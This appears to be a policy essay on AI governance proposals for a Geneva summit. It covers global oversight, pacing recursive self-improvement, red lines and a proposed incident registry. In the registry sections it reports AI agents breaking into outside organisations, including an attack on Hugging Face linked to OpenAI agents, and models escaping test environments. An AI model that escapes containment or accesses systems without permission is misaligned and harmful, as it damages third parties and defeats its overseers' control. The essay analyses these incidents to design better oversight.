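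The leaders did not ask for a slowdown (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*), define the thresholds or set up an agency (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*). Ministers in Seoul had planned to propose thresholds by early 2025, so Geneva would be an obvious place to resume that work.

Stubb would like a body within the UN system similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, but he left the UN connection open so that nobody would reject the idea for that reason alone. Støre hoped the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take it up, according to Enikos's *AI: 22 χώρες ζητούν να παραμείνει «υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο»*, a Greek report of a Politico interview.

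The main obstacle is that the United States and China did not sign. Britain, South Korea, France and India, the four countries that have hosted AI summits, did not sign either, according to Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global për të menaxhuar rreziqet*. The United Arab Emirates, which will host the 2028 summit, did sign, so it has already said that governments should explore such an institution.

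On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a narrower proposal in an open letter about models that can carry out cyberattacks. They want an international body to set containment standards, or rules for keeping a model inside its test environment, and to run a registry of significant security incidents. They also want new frontier models to be "air-gapped" at first, meaning run on computers with no connection to outside networks. Developers, they say, should adopt strict standards immediately, while governments work on formal oversight (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

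Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly show engineering failures, not existential risks. The signatories partly agree about the causes. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reported that they blamed some incidents on "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Better containment would help on either view, so governments don't have to settle the disagreement first.

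A few days before the letter, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But her superior, Ursula von der Leyen, had signed the September statement, which suggests that the European Commission has not decided how much it wants beyond the Act.

### Pacing AI development

Some people inside the AI companies want governments to prepare for stronger measures. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Dario Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

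The signatories worry about AI systems that do the research to build better ones. Each generation could then speed up work on the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and people might not have time to understand or control the results. They want the option to slow down, not an immediate pause. No company or country has that option now, because one that slows down alone falls behind its rivals (Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

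The signatories disagree about how far to go. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes they will not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather plan ahead than panic in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

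In September Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development, as The Straits Times reported. An agreement that slowed everyone might not hurt their companies, because it could protect those already in front. But in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil society organisations also urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed world leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*).

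Ministers in Geneva could not agree on a slowdown while the American and Chinese governments reject one. They could ask the safety institutes to report to the 2028 summit on what companies would have to measure and disclose for governments to know if automated research was speeding up. Without such measurements, nobody could check whether a country was keeping a promise to slow down.

### Access and development

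Many developing countries support the agenda India set in New Delhi and want affordable computing power and models that work in their languages. The EU supports much of this. It warned at the Global Dialogue that models trained on only a few languages can be less accurate and more expensive for people who speak others, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*.

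A more ambitious plan would have mid-sized economies build their own frontier models. According to a memo described by Uppsala University (2026), these countries must otherwise either adopt foreign systems and depend on whoever controls them, or limit their use of AI and risk falling behind. The memo proposes that they pool computing power, energy, talent and data in a multinational partnership.

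Money is one obstacle to access, since nobody in New Delhi promised to pay for it. Export controls are the other, because a declaration in favour of affordable access cannot help a country whose supplier's government has cut it off. When the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's latest models in June, French President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the dangers, but called the reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity.

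The leaders who signed the September statement want countries in every region to have scientific expertise and trusted evaluation of AI, which would serve both access and safety. A government or company could bring a specific offer to Geneva, such as training places for evaluators or free computing time for tests in neglected languages. Schneider has already promised to help less well-resourced groups find their way around the many forums on AI, which is useful but much more modest.

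### Rights and accountability

Civil society groups, including those at the Global Network Initiative's workshop, support an agenda on rights most strongly. The EU has also asked for more respect for human rights through the UN's Global Dialogue (EEAS's *EU Statement*). Nobel laureates and former heads of government joined The Elders in *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), which says a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens.

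The most concrete request is for "red lines". In 2025, 200 experts and public figures called for international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and on dangerous behaviour by AI systems, such as copying themselves without human involvement. They suggested that countries draft the bans, scientists publish standards for checking them, and international forums endorse them by the end of 2026, before governments negotiate a treaty (eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*). By early December 2026, no forum appeared to have endorsed them.

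A different question is who is accountable when an AI agent causes harm. It could be the developer, the company that uses the agent or the person who gave it a task. At the Global Dialogue, the EU called agents a new area of governance. Ministers could compare their countries' liability laws, but only legislators and courts can decide who is liable.

The main obstacle is that some governments would have to restrain themselves. A ban on mass surveillance, for example, would apply to police and intelligence services as well as companies. Negotiators also know that the New Delhi text, which leaves out human rights, attracted many more countries than the Paris text. Switzerland should still put human rights back into the declaration. China's signature in Paris suggests that such wording would not automatically drive away governments with poor human rights records.

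### Investment and adoption

Switzerland, like nearly every host, wants investment. Digitalswitzerland, the country's umbrella organisation for digitalisation, sees the summit as a chance to promote Switzerland as a leading location for trustworthy AI (digitalswitzerland's *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva*). It has invited organisations to show their innovations at a side event and to support a national AI plan with 23 actions (digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*).

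The EU has similar ambitions. The EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes an "AI-first approach" that would bring AI into industrial production. The EU is also turning its public supercomputers into "AI Factories".

This agenda gives governments little to negotiate. They compete for the same data centres and engineers, and a company that wants to build in France or India can do so without a summit declaration. The Swiss can leave most of this to the side event and AI for Good.

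### How an incident registry would work

The incident registry is the best candidate for a concrete result in Geneva. The scientists asked for one, and the September statement also includes a request to share reports of serious incidents. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) contains a useful model for individual countries. A developer would have to tell a government agency about an incident immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering it, so that the agency could coordinate emergency measures to limit the harm.

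That proposal defines an incident as any event that weakens a claim in a developer's "national security case", meaning its argument that the system does not threaten national security. If a company claims that its model cannot reach the internet during tests, any case where the model does so counts as an incident, even if nobody is harmed. But a company that claims very little would have few incidents to report, so an international registry needs a definition that does not depend on what each company wrote beforehand.

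The table shows one possible design. The 24-hour limit comes from the 2025 proposal, and the 15-day limit is California's limit for most critical safety incidents.

| Question | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | Any organisation that develops or tests frontier models; victims may report too |
| What? | Any case where an AI system reaches a computer, network or data without permission, or escapes its test environment |
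| To whom? | An agency in the developer's home country, which sends a short summary to the international registry |
| How quickly? | First notice within 24 hours of discovery, and a fuller account within 15 days |
| When does the public learn of it? | When the company has fixed the weakness, and after six months at the latest |

Companies would be more willing to share details if they reported to their home country first. A full description of a security weakness could help attackers, and few American companies would send one directly to a body that included China. The international summary could leave out the technical method but describe the kind of system involved, what it reached and how the company stopped it.

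OpenAI took a week to connect the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, so its 24-hour deadline for reporting to such a registry would have fallen eight days after the attack ended. A report from Hugging Face would have come much sooner. The registry could then have asked every company testing hacking agents that week to check its records, and OpenAI might have recognised its agents earlier.

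A deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic investigated only after OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to, and found that its models had broken into outside organisations months earlier. Companies should therefore check their test records at fixed intervals and confirm to the agency that they have done so, even when they find nothing.

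### What ministers could settle in two days

Ministers could adopt a definition and a short reporting form, and name a contact in each country. They could also choose who will keep the registry at first and set a starting date. At the same meeting, companies could promise to submit reports, as they promised safety frameworks in Seoul.

Two days would be enough only if negotiators had nearly finished the text beforehand. A Road to Geneva event in early 2027 could test the form on the July attack. People from OpenAI and Hugging Face could explain what they knew on each day, and officials could see whether the rules would have produced a useful report.

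The hardest choice would be who keeps the registry. The scientists want an international body to keep it, but that body does not exist yet. The network of safety institutes could keep it in the meantime, because its members already test models together. China was not a founding member of the network, but the United States could use its new incident channel to pass the most serious warnings to China.

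Not every country would have to agree. In April, ICT4Peace published planning questions that allow for practical tools as by-products of the summit, outside its official outcome. If the United States objected to mentioning the registry in the declaration, a smaller group could still start it in Geneva, but it would be much less useful without the country where most frontier companies are based.

### What would still need law

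With a voluntary registry, careful companies will look the most dangerous if they report every escape and careless ones report nothing. The scientists had good reason to say that voluntary promises are not enough.

Only a law can require every developer to report incidents and impose fines on those that do not. Investigators would also need legal powers to read a company's records, and employees would need protection if they reported an incident their managers wanted to hide. Legislators would have to decide whether to allow a company's report as evidence against it in court. A company that fears lawsuits will report as little as possible, but victims should not lose their right to compensation because the company reported the incident.

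California and the EU already require some reporting. If both adopted the Geneva definition, a company could use the same report in both places. Governments elsewhere could copy the definition into their own laws, and the voluntary registry would gradually include more companies that are required by law to report.

### Which proposals suit a summit?

A voluntary summit works best for steps that governments and companies can take without waiting for others. A treaty makes more sense where someone could gain by cheating, because the others will want binding rules and a way to verify compliance. Technical details belong with specialists, who can revise them more often than ministers meet.

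| Proposal | Best place for it | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident registry | Summit, then national law | Willing countries and companies can start at once |
| Company promises on containment | Summit | The companies are there to make them |
| Detailed containment standards and tests | Standards body, with the safety institutes | Engineers will have to update them often |
| Pooled computing power and shared models | Small group of states | Members have to pay and trust each other |
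| Pacing automated AI research | United States and China first, then a treaty | Either country could defeat the plan by staying out |
| Institution that verifies compliance | Treaty | Inspectors need legal access |
| Red lines | Treaty, with a summit or the UN endorsing a draft | Voluntary bans would not stop those who break them |
| Compulsory testing and responsibility for agents | National and EU law | Regulators and courts have to enforce the rules |
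| Investment deals | Side events | They need no agreement between governments |

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested something close to the standards body. He wants the US government to help set up an organisation that would develop tests for AI risks and run them on new models before wide release, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Specialists can decide how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon. Ministers should still discuss thresholds at the summits once the specialists have given them a draft, because how much of that risk to tolerate is a political decision.

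The proposals that could do most about severe risks are also the hardest for a summit to deliver. An institution that inspects AI companies would matter far more than a registry, but it would take years to negotiate and would need American and Chinese consent. Ministers in Geneva could give the 20 or so governments that support such an institution a place to work out what it would inspect, without claiming that every government at the summit had agreed.

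The Emirates could continue both efforts in 2028. By then the registry could have run for some months, and ministers could ask which companies had reported incidents and which had not. The reports would also help them decide what an inspector would need to see, which the September statement left open.
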